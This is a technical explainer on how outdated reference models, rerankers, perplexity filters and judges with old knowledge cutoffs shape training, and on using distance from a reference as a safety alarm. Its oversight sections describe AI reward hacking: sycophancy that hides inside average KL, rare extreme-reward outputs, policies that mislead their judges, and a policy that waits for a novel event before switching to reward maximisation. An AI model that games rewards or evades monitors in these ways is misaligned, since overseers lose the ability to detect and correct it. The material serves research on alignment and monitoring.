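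The closed-form optimum under a KL penalty makes the same trade-off, with β in place of λ, but less strictly. With a reward gap of 0.9 and β at 0.1, the optimal policy would choose the new name over the old one 47% of the time, whereas a reranker with the same settings never chooses the new name if the old one is among the candidates.

Drawing more samples then makes the final answer worse. If the policy answers "Brandt" 90% of the time and "Abbott" 10%, a single sample is wrong 10% of the time. The chance of at least one "Abbott" is 34% with four samples and 81% with 16. If an "Abbott" is among the samples, the reranker picks it whenever the reward gap is below 0.91.

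Averaging the log-probability over the tokens, as SimPO does, reduces the handicap on a single fact. If two 20-token sentences differ only in the mayor's name, the handicap falls from 0.91 to about 0.05. Averaging helps much less with a new tool-call format, in which many tokens are improbable. All of these figures are calculations, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often likelihood reranking discards correct recent facts.

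### Filtering training data by perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) · ln π(text))

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *SynthCoder* (2025), which trains models to complete code, discards the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity under the base model and the 5% with the highest. It treats the lowest as already mastered and the highest as more likely to contain errors. *MM-GEN* (2025) filters generated data for vision-language models more strictly, keeping only the middle half by perplexity.

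A correct statement is also likely to have high perplexity if the scoring model never had the chance to learn it. The effect of a single unfamiliar fact is smaller in longer texts. Suppose the older model gives every token a probability of 0.5 except the mayor's name. Naming the new mayor raises the perplexity of a 20-token answer from 1.9 to 3.1, but naming the mayor once in a 500-token article raises it only from 2.00 to 2.03. A perplexity filter is therefore more likely to remove short question-and-answer pairs about recent events than long articles about them. It could also remove long examples in an unfamiliar format, because the older model would give many of their tokens a low probability.

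The scoring model need not be out of date. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a method that trains a small, 125-million-parameter model on a random sample of a dataset and uses it to filter the rest. That model is weak, but its training data is as recent as the data it filters. Another method in the survey uses GPT-2, released in 2019, without further training. Because this method selects challenging examples, it might keep material about recent events that GPT-2 was not trained on.

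Comparing perplexity under two models can help separate new knowledge from errors. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) uses the difference in perplexity between models to find specialized knowledge worth passing on. Garbled text should have high perplexity under both an old and a new model, while a recent fact should have high perplexity only under the old one. This works only if some model has already learned the fact, so the comparison can't select the data that first teaches it. As with reranking, nobody seems to have directly measured how many recent facts or new formats perplexity filters remove.

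### Do judges prefer familiar text?

A model judge outputs a grade or a winner rather than a log-probability, but its preferences may still depend on how predictable the text is to the model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested favoured responses with lower perplexity. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges gave an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to responses from their own model family and −1.38 to those from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference for the judge's own family by 61%, although a shared cause such as real quality could explain part of the reduction.

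Other experiments suggest that familiarity plays a smaller role. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs of similar perplexity and found that judges still favoured their own on coding tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), changing only the stated author of a text changed its score, which familiarity cannot explain. Judges probably do have some preference for predictable text, but none of these experiments tested whether that preference disadvantages text containing newer knowledge.

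Human labels may add to the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators favoured responses that were likely under a base model, even among responses matched for correctness. A reward model trained on such labels would favour conventional answers, and the λ term in the reranking formula would penalize unconventional ones a second time.

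### Grading tool calls

Reward models can grade poorly when outputs are in formats they were not trained on. In *ToolRM* (2025), Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues built a test of 1,500 user requests, each with a correct tool call and an incorrect one. They collected the incorrect calls from 25 models. In 650 cases the mistake was a wrong parameter value, such as five players instead of six in a game.

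The team tested eight general reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, chosen partly because they did well on ordinary text. Most did poorly at telling a correct tool call from an incorrect one, but six large language models acting as judges all scored above 80%. The team then trained its own reward models on 180,000 examples of tool use, and the 14-billion-parameter version did best of all, which suggests that suitable training can matter more than size.

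This experiment tests the effect of a grader's unfamiliarity with a format, not the effect of its age. Because both candidates are tool calls, the results also don't show whether a reward model would prefer a chatty guess about the weather to a correct request to the weather service. *ToolRM* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, objects that the test covers only single-turn tasks and that strong reward models can spot its wrong answers too easily.

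### Judges with an earlier knowledge cutoff

A model may deny that an event happened if it occurred after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test by *Wired* in which ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after the event. A judge model that makes the same mistake would mark a correct answer as false.

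*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this kind of error with academic citations. It gave models bibliographic entries and asked whether each was real or invented. The main test used real papers from 2021 to 2023. A later test used 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, along with 148 invented or altered entries. The table shows the share of real papers that models wrongly flagged.

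| Model | 2021–2023 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

A comparison between two OpenAI models links the errors more directly to the cutoff. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024, and GPT-5.4's in August 2025. GPT-5.1 flagged 99.3% of the real papers from 2025, while GPT-5.4 flagged 56.8%. For papers from 2024 or earlier, the rates were 56.2% and 28.0%. A newer judge therefore reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them, since GPT-5.4 still flagged more than a quarter of the papers that its training data could have covered.

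The results for the two Claude models show that a judge need not treat unfamiliar papers as fake. The models may have seen some of these papers in training, but Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the real papers that it reported being unable to recall. Changing the prompt's wording shifted a model's error rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the models.

Evidence from general fact-checking is less consistent. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025, using an F1 score that weights true and false claims equally. GPT-4o fell from 70.1 to 48.7, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 72.9 to 64.4. GPT-4o also answered "unknown" 29% of the time, up from 7.5%. The F1 scores combine true claims marked false with false claims marked true, so they don't isolate the error that hurts an up-to-date policy.

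*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found the reverse. GPT-4o classified 80.5% of claims from after its cutoff correctly, compared with 72.6% of earlier ones. The paper points out that a recent claim may concern an older event, which the model could have learned about in training. Most of the later claims may also have been false, in which case a model that rejects anything unfamiliar would be right most of the time.

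### Reminders and dates

The simplest fix is to tell the judge that its knowledge may be out of date. Kim and colleagues added a note saying that the judge's training data has a cutoff and that it should answer "uncertain" if a paper could be newer than the cutoff or if it cannot recall the paper. The error rates below exclude the "uncertain" answers.

| Model | Recent real papers flagged, before | After | "Uncertain" on recent entries | "Uncertain" on older entries |
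|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 stopped making false accusations mainly because they stopped giving verdicts. Only Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about recent papers while still judging most older ones. If a filter discards "uncertain" items, the reminder saves very few recent papers when GPT-5.1 or Qwen3 does the grading.

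Giving the current date can help a model that has already learned both the old and the new fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), some models answered with an outdated fact even though they could also produce the newer one. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. The experiment tested question answering, not grading, and a date can't supply a fact the model never learned.

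### Search and supplied sources

Web search provides the missing facts. When Yang and colleagues added it, GPT-4o's F1 score on the whole benchmark rose from 64.5 to 83.8, and the Chinese model Moonshot-V1's rose from 63.5 to 87.0. To save money, they reran only the items that the models had first got wrong. This probably overstates the gain, because search had no chance to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

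Search can also cause a model to flag more real papers as fake. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five database lookups per citation. On the 2021–2023 papers, it caught more fakes (96.7%, up from 83.7%) but also flagged more real papers (47.8%, up from 41.1%). It tended to treat a paper's absence from one database as proof that the paper was fake, although each database is incomplete. Recent papers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, since some databases take weeks or months to add them.

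The order of the checks mattered a lot. When a rule-based program checked each citation first and passed only the unclear ones to Sonnet 4.6, the system caught 99.0% of fakes and flagged 3.7% of real papers. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the benchmark, so they regard this result as an upper bound.

A developer can also give the judge the correct answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow that answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. They replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade against the replacements. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost less than 3 percentage points on every dataset.

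A new mayor is more like the plausible replacements that the team also tried. GPT-4o lost 8.4 points on these in FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, but only 2.1 when it reasoned step by step before grading. Facts that change quickly caused the least trouble. Supplying the answer therefore seems to work fairly well for recent facts, at least with stronger judges. Step-by-step reasoning does not always help, however, and it increased GPT-4o's loss on the random science replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

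The supplied answer must also be current, because a judge that follows an old answer key will repeat its errors even if the judge has newer information. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of the official answers were outdated by July 2025. One answer still gave China as the most populous country. GPT-4o mini lost credit for an up-to-date answer on 17–24% of these questions. The team's automatic fact search was about 90% accurate, so these figures are approximate.

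Incomplete sources can be worse than none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to detect answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges saw summaries of both documents and, in some runs, a line from a record of replacements from which the team had deleted half the entries. The table covers the 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing.

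| Judge | Caught from the summaries alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Rewording the line from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost, but false alarms about documents that were still valid also returned.

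Models are also poor at detecting false sources about events after their cutoff. In *FutureBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini adopted more than 91% of the false answers planted in passages about such events, even when told to verify them. The same instruction made Claude 3.7 more cautious, but its accuracy on true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0% because it declined to answer more often. These models were answering questions, but a judge given the same passages would have the same difficulty because it too would have no independent knowledge of the events.

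### When the surviving outputs become training data

Developers often train the next model on the outputs that pass a filter, so any bias in the filter compounds with each round. Suppose a model cites only real papers, half of them recent. GPT-5.1 removes the citations it classifies as fake, and developers retrain the model to match the mix that remains. At the error rates Kim and colleagues measured, 24% of the recent citations and 59% of the older ones pass. The share of recent papers falls from 50% to 29% after one round, 14% after two and 6% after three.

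With a fixed KL penalty, the policy settles at one compromise between the reward and the reference, whereas repeated filtering applies the handicap again in every round. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues analysed repeated filtering for linear regression. Their verifier accepts data points that are close enough to its own predictions. Early rounds can improve the model because the filter removes noise. In the long run, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's own central estimate, so any bias in the verifier remains. A stricter filter changes how fast the model's estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

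The early gains can be large. After 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, an image model that started from 500 handwritten digits produced sharp digits comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 originals. An older judge may likewise improve a model's grammar and reasoning for several rounds while gradually removing recent facts. A developer who tracks only average quality could miss the loss.

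No experiment seems to have tracked recent facts through repeated rounds of filtering and training with an outdated language-model judge. Such a test would need a fixed set of questions about events after the judge's cutoff, repeated each round. Adding independently checked recent examples that bypass the filter should slow the loss of recent facts, because those examples enter the training data regardless of how the judge would have graded them.

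## What distance from the reference tells an overseer

Overseers who trust an older model can also use it as a safety check, treating distance from it as a measure of risk. They may limit KL divergence from it during training or flag finished outputs to which it assigns low probability. Both uses assume that acceptable behaviour resembles the older model's and that harmful behaviour does not.

### Counting false alarms

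Suppose a new model produces 10,000 outputs. In 2,000 of them, it makes a legitimate call to a tool that the older model never learned to use, and an alarm based on distance flags 60% of these. Ten other outputs are harmful, and the alarm flags 30% of those. Assume it flags none of the remaining 7,990. Reviewers receive 1,203 flagged outputs, of which 3 are harmful.

About one in 1,000 outputs chosen at random would be harmful, compared with one in 401 flagged outputs, so the alarm is slightly better than chance. Among tool calls, it can be worse than chance. If all ten harmful outputs are tool calls, 0.25% of the flagged calls are harmful, compared with 0.87% of the unflagged ones (7 of 807).

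The table shows how two changes to the alarm affect the count. All the rates are illustrative.

| Alarm | False alarms | Harmful outputs caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, one threshold | 1,200 | 3 | 0.25% |
| Latest approved checkpoint, one threshold | 40 | 3 | 7% |
| Older model, separate threshold for tool calls | 20 | 2 | 9% |

The second row assumes that the approved checkpoint already uses the tool, so the alarm flags only 2% of legitimate calls. The number caught stays at 3 only if the checkpoint does not share the harmful behaviour. If five of the ten harmful outputs reflect behaviour the checkpoint shares, and the alarm misses all five, the expected number caught falls to 1.5.

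In the third row, the overseer raises the threshold for tool calls until the alarm flags only 1% of legitimate ones. Half of the harmful outputs are tool calls, and the higher threshold cuts the detection rate for those from 30% to 10%. The rate for the other half stays at 30%.

Ordinary outputs would also cause some false alarms. If the alarm flagged 1% of them, the extra 80 flags would reduce the share in both lower rows to about 2%. Neither change helps catch the seven or eight harmful outputs that the alarm misses.

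### Harmful content in familiar wording

An alarm based on distance misses harmful outputs to which the reference assigns high probability. *Abbott* was a harmless example of an error that an outdated model shares, but a wrong drug dose in standard medical prose would be just as close to the reference. If the reference predates safety training, a harmful answer may be close to it and a refusal far from it.

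*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that KL divergence combines all deviations into one number, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone while adding very little to the total. Suppose the reference flatters the user in one reply out of ten and the new model does so in every reply. If nothing else changes, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats per reply. The tool call in the earlier example has a log-ratio of 13.8 nats, so ranking outputs by distance would put it far above the flattery.

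### An uncertain reference permits too much

A pretrained reference model imitates the people whose text it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people. Training teaches the imitator to give reasonable probability to what people do, but not to fully rule out what they would never do. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the imitator also takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from the imitator is zero but its divergence from the people is infinite.

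The gap matters most in new situations, where the imitator has no data to rule out possible behaviors. The formal argument uses an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that has predicted people well so far, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on acts to maximize the policy's reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the shorter one's weight.

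An RL policy can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching to reward maximization. The switch adds about Δ · ln 2 nats to the policy's distance from the reference, where Δ is the length in bits of the extra instructions it requires, no matter how long the policy continues afterward. If those instructions take 20 bits, the switch adds 14 nats, about the same as the unfamiliar tool call. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

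Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference model, and they capped the agent's total divergence from it over a 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

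The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its divergence budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to continued silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

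When the team lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, divergence per token fell, but silent turns stayed as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. An overseer who tracks average divergence per token could therefore see it improve while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

The theory concerns an ideal predictor, which a neural network only loosely resembles, and a silent teacher is a mild failure. The experiment also does not test the theory's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe. But an outdated reference is probably more exposed to this problem, because more of what the policy encounters is new to the reference. The same reference can therefore constrain the policy too much when it uses a new tool and too little when it faces a new situation.

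As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted people assigns to it. If one of those models is correct, a limit on distance from this reference is at least as strict as the same limit on distance from the people. When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such a reference for language models. It would also make the false-alarm problem worse, since a single plausible model that lacks the new tool would make every call to that tool look forbidden.

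### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

Even a perfect reference gives limited protection if the reward has large enough errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward without improving true quality, while diverging very little from the reference.

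Suppose the reference produces an output with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, raises its average reward by about 10 at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If the reference produces rewards above a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, a policy that also produces one in every 100,000 responses adds about another 10 to its average reward and 0.0003 nats to its divergence. With a light tail, extreme rewards are much rarer. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t), a policy that exceeded 1,000 in 1% of its responses would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

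Each of the extreme outputs has a log-ratio of about 16 nats, even though the average is 0.15 nats, which would reassure most overseers. An alarm that checks outputs individually could catch these extreme outputs, but reviewers would still have to pick them out from legitimate tool calls with log-ratios of 13.8 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality rises without limit as β falls. The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, and the sequence was so improbable that this would require a divergence of 13 nats.

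The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is harder to defend. The team notes that earlier work by Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell as a policy optimized a reward model, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. The team suspects that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be worse.

### When the penalty did not prevent reward hacking

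A reward with a fixed maximum cannot have a heavy tail, but a policy can still exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge of responses to general instructions. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies with GRPO, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward. The gold judge graded the policies on about 1,000 held-out prompts.

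Every policy trained with a judge that scores without first reasoning ended up hacking the reward. Most reached the training judge's maximum score, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

The team then tried KL penalties with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and the largest of these judges, which has 14 billion parameters. They set β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the runs showed reward hacking similar to that in the run without a penalty.

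This seems to conflict with the earlier GSM8K experiment, in which a penalty with β = 0.05 limited reward hacking under a weak judge. Both teams put the penalty in the loss, so its placement does not explain the difference, but the type of exploit might. Stray brackets and invented tags are improbable under the reference, whereas a judge of open-ended answers may reward faults that read like normal prose. If an exploit gains 4 points and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy raises its log-odds by 40, which makes it dominant unless its probability under the reference is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. GRPO rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but the probability of a flattering tone would easily exceed that threshold, while that of a page of brackets might not.

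The two experiments also measured different outcomes. The GSM8K comparison measured how much accuracy remained, whereas Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps and checked whether hacking occurred at any point. A penalty that slows hacking without preventing it would look useful in the GSM8K comparison and ineffective in theirs.

The independent judge revealed the problem, but it was not fully reliable either. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from it largely by learning to mislead it.

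### What distance does predict

Distance from the reference is a better gauge of forgetting than of harm. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the close relationship mentioned earlier (R² = 0.96) in a small image classifier. They trained the network to recognize digits and clothing, continued training on a digit task alone, and recorded how much accuracy on clothing it lost. They predicted this loss from forward KL on the new task. Reverse KL, the usual RL penalty, did almost as well (0.93), while measures of change in the network's weights or internal activity reached at most 0.58.

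In language models the relationship was looser, with an R² of 0.71. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many settings, and tested old skills on six unrelated benchmarks. RL without a KL penalty preserved those skills better than SFT at the same level of performance on the new task. They propose that this is because RL reinforces responses the model already gives, so among the many ways to solve a task it tends to find one close to the original.

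They also tested this explanation directly in the digit task by computing the correct labels that required the smallest divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it comes from a toy problem.

An overseer could use this result to decide when to retest old skills. It helps less in judging whether a particular change is good, because a model that replaces "Abbott" with "Brandt" also moves away from the reference.

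*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between divergence and forgetting by fine-tuning models on 5,000 synthetic news passages that contradicted what they had learned, and separately on biomedical documents. On the news passages, greater divergence went with more forgetting of instruction-following and mathematics, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each of these correlations comes from only six training runs, so they weaken the case for a general law but don't refute it.

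The same experiments show how a KL penalty toward the old model affects fine-tuning when facts change. The table gives scores before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning without the penalty, and after fine-tuning with the penalty at β = 0.1.

| Model | Changed facts: before / after / with penalty | Mathematics: before / after / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.4 / 44.6 / 37.4 | 37.2 / 23.9 / 36.2 |
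| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.5 / 40.9 / 40.1 | 49.9 / 24.5 / 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 / 35.1 / 33.7 | 20.9 / 14.7 / 16.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 / 35.4 / 30.8 | 79.7 / 71.9 / 70.3 |

The penalty reduced learning of the new facts in all four models, by 0.8 to 7.2 points. It nearly restored mathematics performance in the smallest model, recovered little of it in two others and did not help Qwen3-8B. A lower learning rate was a better compromise for Qwen2.5-7B, which then scored 36.3 on the changed facts and 45.2 on mathematics.

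Three papers challenge the idea that RL is inherently safer than SFT for old skills. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT forgets far less than many papers report, and notes that some of them used fixed settings or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forgetting after SFT depends on the source of the examples. When Qwen3-32B wrote them, Gemma-3-12B forgot much more than Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives a simplified case in which SFT forgets less than RL when the original distribution has a single peak. These results leave room for distance to matter, since examples from an unrelated model probably pull the student further from its starting point.

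Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with RL. The RL model retained more of its old skills than the SFT model even though it was further from the original in KL divergence. It also shared more of the internal components that the original used for the task (68% against 52%). However, the paper measures divergence on the old tasks, not the new one, so it does not directly test the relationship in *RL's Razor*.

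Divergence on old tasks does provide a guarantee when it is small. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on how much performance can change. For a score between 0 and 1, the change is at most

√(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence per response on the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, while at 2 nats the bound allows any change at all. Because it is only an upper limit, a model can exceed 2 nats and lose nothing, as the RL model's results suggest.

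The same inequality applies to refusals. If an overseer measures a distance of 0.02 nats from the reference on a set of harmful prompts, the new model's refusal rate on those prompts is within 10 points of the reference's. This is useful if the reference refuses reliably, but otherwise it only guarantees that the new model is about equally unreliable.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An overseer can also use an older model to see what changed, without treating every change as a fault. Researchers call this model diffing. In the false-alarm example, a good comparison would list "calls the new tool" once, and a reviewer could approve that change instead of reading 1,200 flagged calls.

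*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to produce such a list. One has a language model describe the differences between two models in plain language. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break text representations into interpretable features. An improved version of the language-model method did about as well as the autoencoder and usually found more abstract differences. It also doesn't require access to the model's internals, which makes it attractive for checking a new release.

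*Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on generic text, compares their next-token scores, and lists the tokens that the newer model favours more often than the older one. This is close to measuring KL divergence, except that it keeps the results for individual tokens instead of combining them into one number. A list headed by flattering adjectives would reveal the sycophantic model that an average divergence missed.

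*IR³* (2026) tries to recover the reward behind the policy's changes from the reference, using the same link between log-ratios and rewards as DPO. From samples of both models, it estimates a reward that would explain the shift, breaks that reward into interpretable features, and looks for features linked to known reward hacking. If the model learned a new tool between the two versions, the estimate should also contain a feature for that, which a reviewer could set aside.

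*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the average difference in internal activity between a model and its fine-tuned version can reveal what the fine-tuning trained it to do, even when measured over only the first few tokens of unrelated text. But *Diff Mining* notes that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to detect. A real update changes many things at once, most of them harmless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a feature found in the newer model.

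An older predecessor differs from the new model in more legitimate ways, and comparing the two can't reveal a fault they share. Auditors therefore still need to test the new model directly, which is also difficult. *Diff Mining* describes a set of exercises in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden reward-model biases, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

Published results don't yet show which comparison method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which studies how to find hidden triggers given only a base model and its fine-tuned version, points out that leading methods are scored differently, one by how many individual inputs it catches and another by a grade for its description of the whole model.

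## Replacing the reference with a newer one

An outdated reference is usually an old copy of the policy, so the obvious remedy is a newer copy. Developers either replace the whole reference at intervals during training or move it gradually toward the policy. Lowering β is simpler and, under ideal conditions, has exactly the same effect as replacing the reference, but it did not work as well in several experiments.

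### Two ways to update the reference

A hard reset, also called a reference reset, works as follows:

1. Copy the starting policy into the reference.
2. Train the policy for a number of steps with the usual penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref).
3. Copy the current policy into the reference, which brings the divergence back to zero, and return to step 2.

A round is the training between two resets. At step 3, some developers also clear the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each update.

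An exponential moving average (EMA) changes the reference a little after every step. If θ stands for the policy's weights and θ_ref for the reference's, the update is

θ_ref ← (1 − α) · θ_ref + α · θ

The reference never changes at α = 0 and is always the current policy at α = 1. At α = 0.01, it is a blend of past policies that are about 100 steps old on average. Both methods need one extra model in memory, just as training with a fixed reference does.

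Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, reset the policy instead. It periodically returned the policy to an average of its own recent weights.

### Why resets are equivalent to a lower β

Ackermann and colleagues give a short proof. The best policy in the first round multiplies the original reference's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

π_1(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

After a reset, π_1 is the reference, so the best policy in the second round is

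π_2(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(2r(x,y)/β)

Every further round adds another r/β to the exponent. After i rounds,

π_i(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/(β/i))

The policy after i rounds is the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. The proof assumes that the reward stays the same and that training reaches the optimum in each round.

Each round adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds. The table continues the earlier examples. In the last row, a learned reward model scores the new mayor's name only 0.1 above the old mayor's.

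| Behaviour | Original probability | β | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, reward gap 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 2% | 99.8% | about 100% |
| New fact, reward gap 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 69% | about 100% | about 100% |
| New fact, reward gap 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |

The second round increases the frequency of the tool call so much because the new reference already makes the call 2% of the time. A policy that always makes the call is 3.8 nats from this reference instead of 13.8, so the penalty is 0.38 instead of 1.38, well below the reward of 1.

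An EMA has a similar effect if the policy reaches its optimum before each update and averaging the weights also averages the log-odds. The second condition is only roughly true of a real network. Under both conditions, each update adds α times the reward gap divided by β to the reference's log-odds, so at α = 0.01, 100 updates move the reference as far as one hard reset.

Errors in the reward accumulate in the same way. If the reward model wrongly scores "Abbott" 0.1 above "Brandt", each round at β = 0.02 divides the odds of the correct name by about 150.

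The equivalence also assumes that the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Suppose SFT has already taught the policy to answer "Brandt" 95% of the time, and the reward model scores both names equally. Under the old reference, the optimal probability of "Brandt" is still 10⁻⁴ for every positive β, so lowering β weakens the pull toward the obsolete answer but doesn't remove it. Copying the policy into the reference before RL starts removes that pull and raises the optimal probability to 95%.

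### Resets against a lower β

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence by training models to summarize Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, both to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries and to measure how often each finished policy's summaries beat the ones supplied with the dataset. They trained a smaller reward model on the labelled pairs and used it for RL.

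The team trained the policies with a variant of GRPO and reset the reference every 200 steps. For the two Pythia models, the team tuned β separately for runs with and without resets.

| Model | After SFT | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

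Resetting the reference model raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three models and had no effect on the fourth, which may have had little room to improve. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. These win rates have no error margins, but gaps of 16 points are unlikely to be noise.

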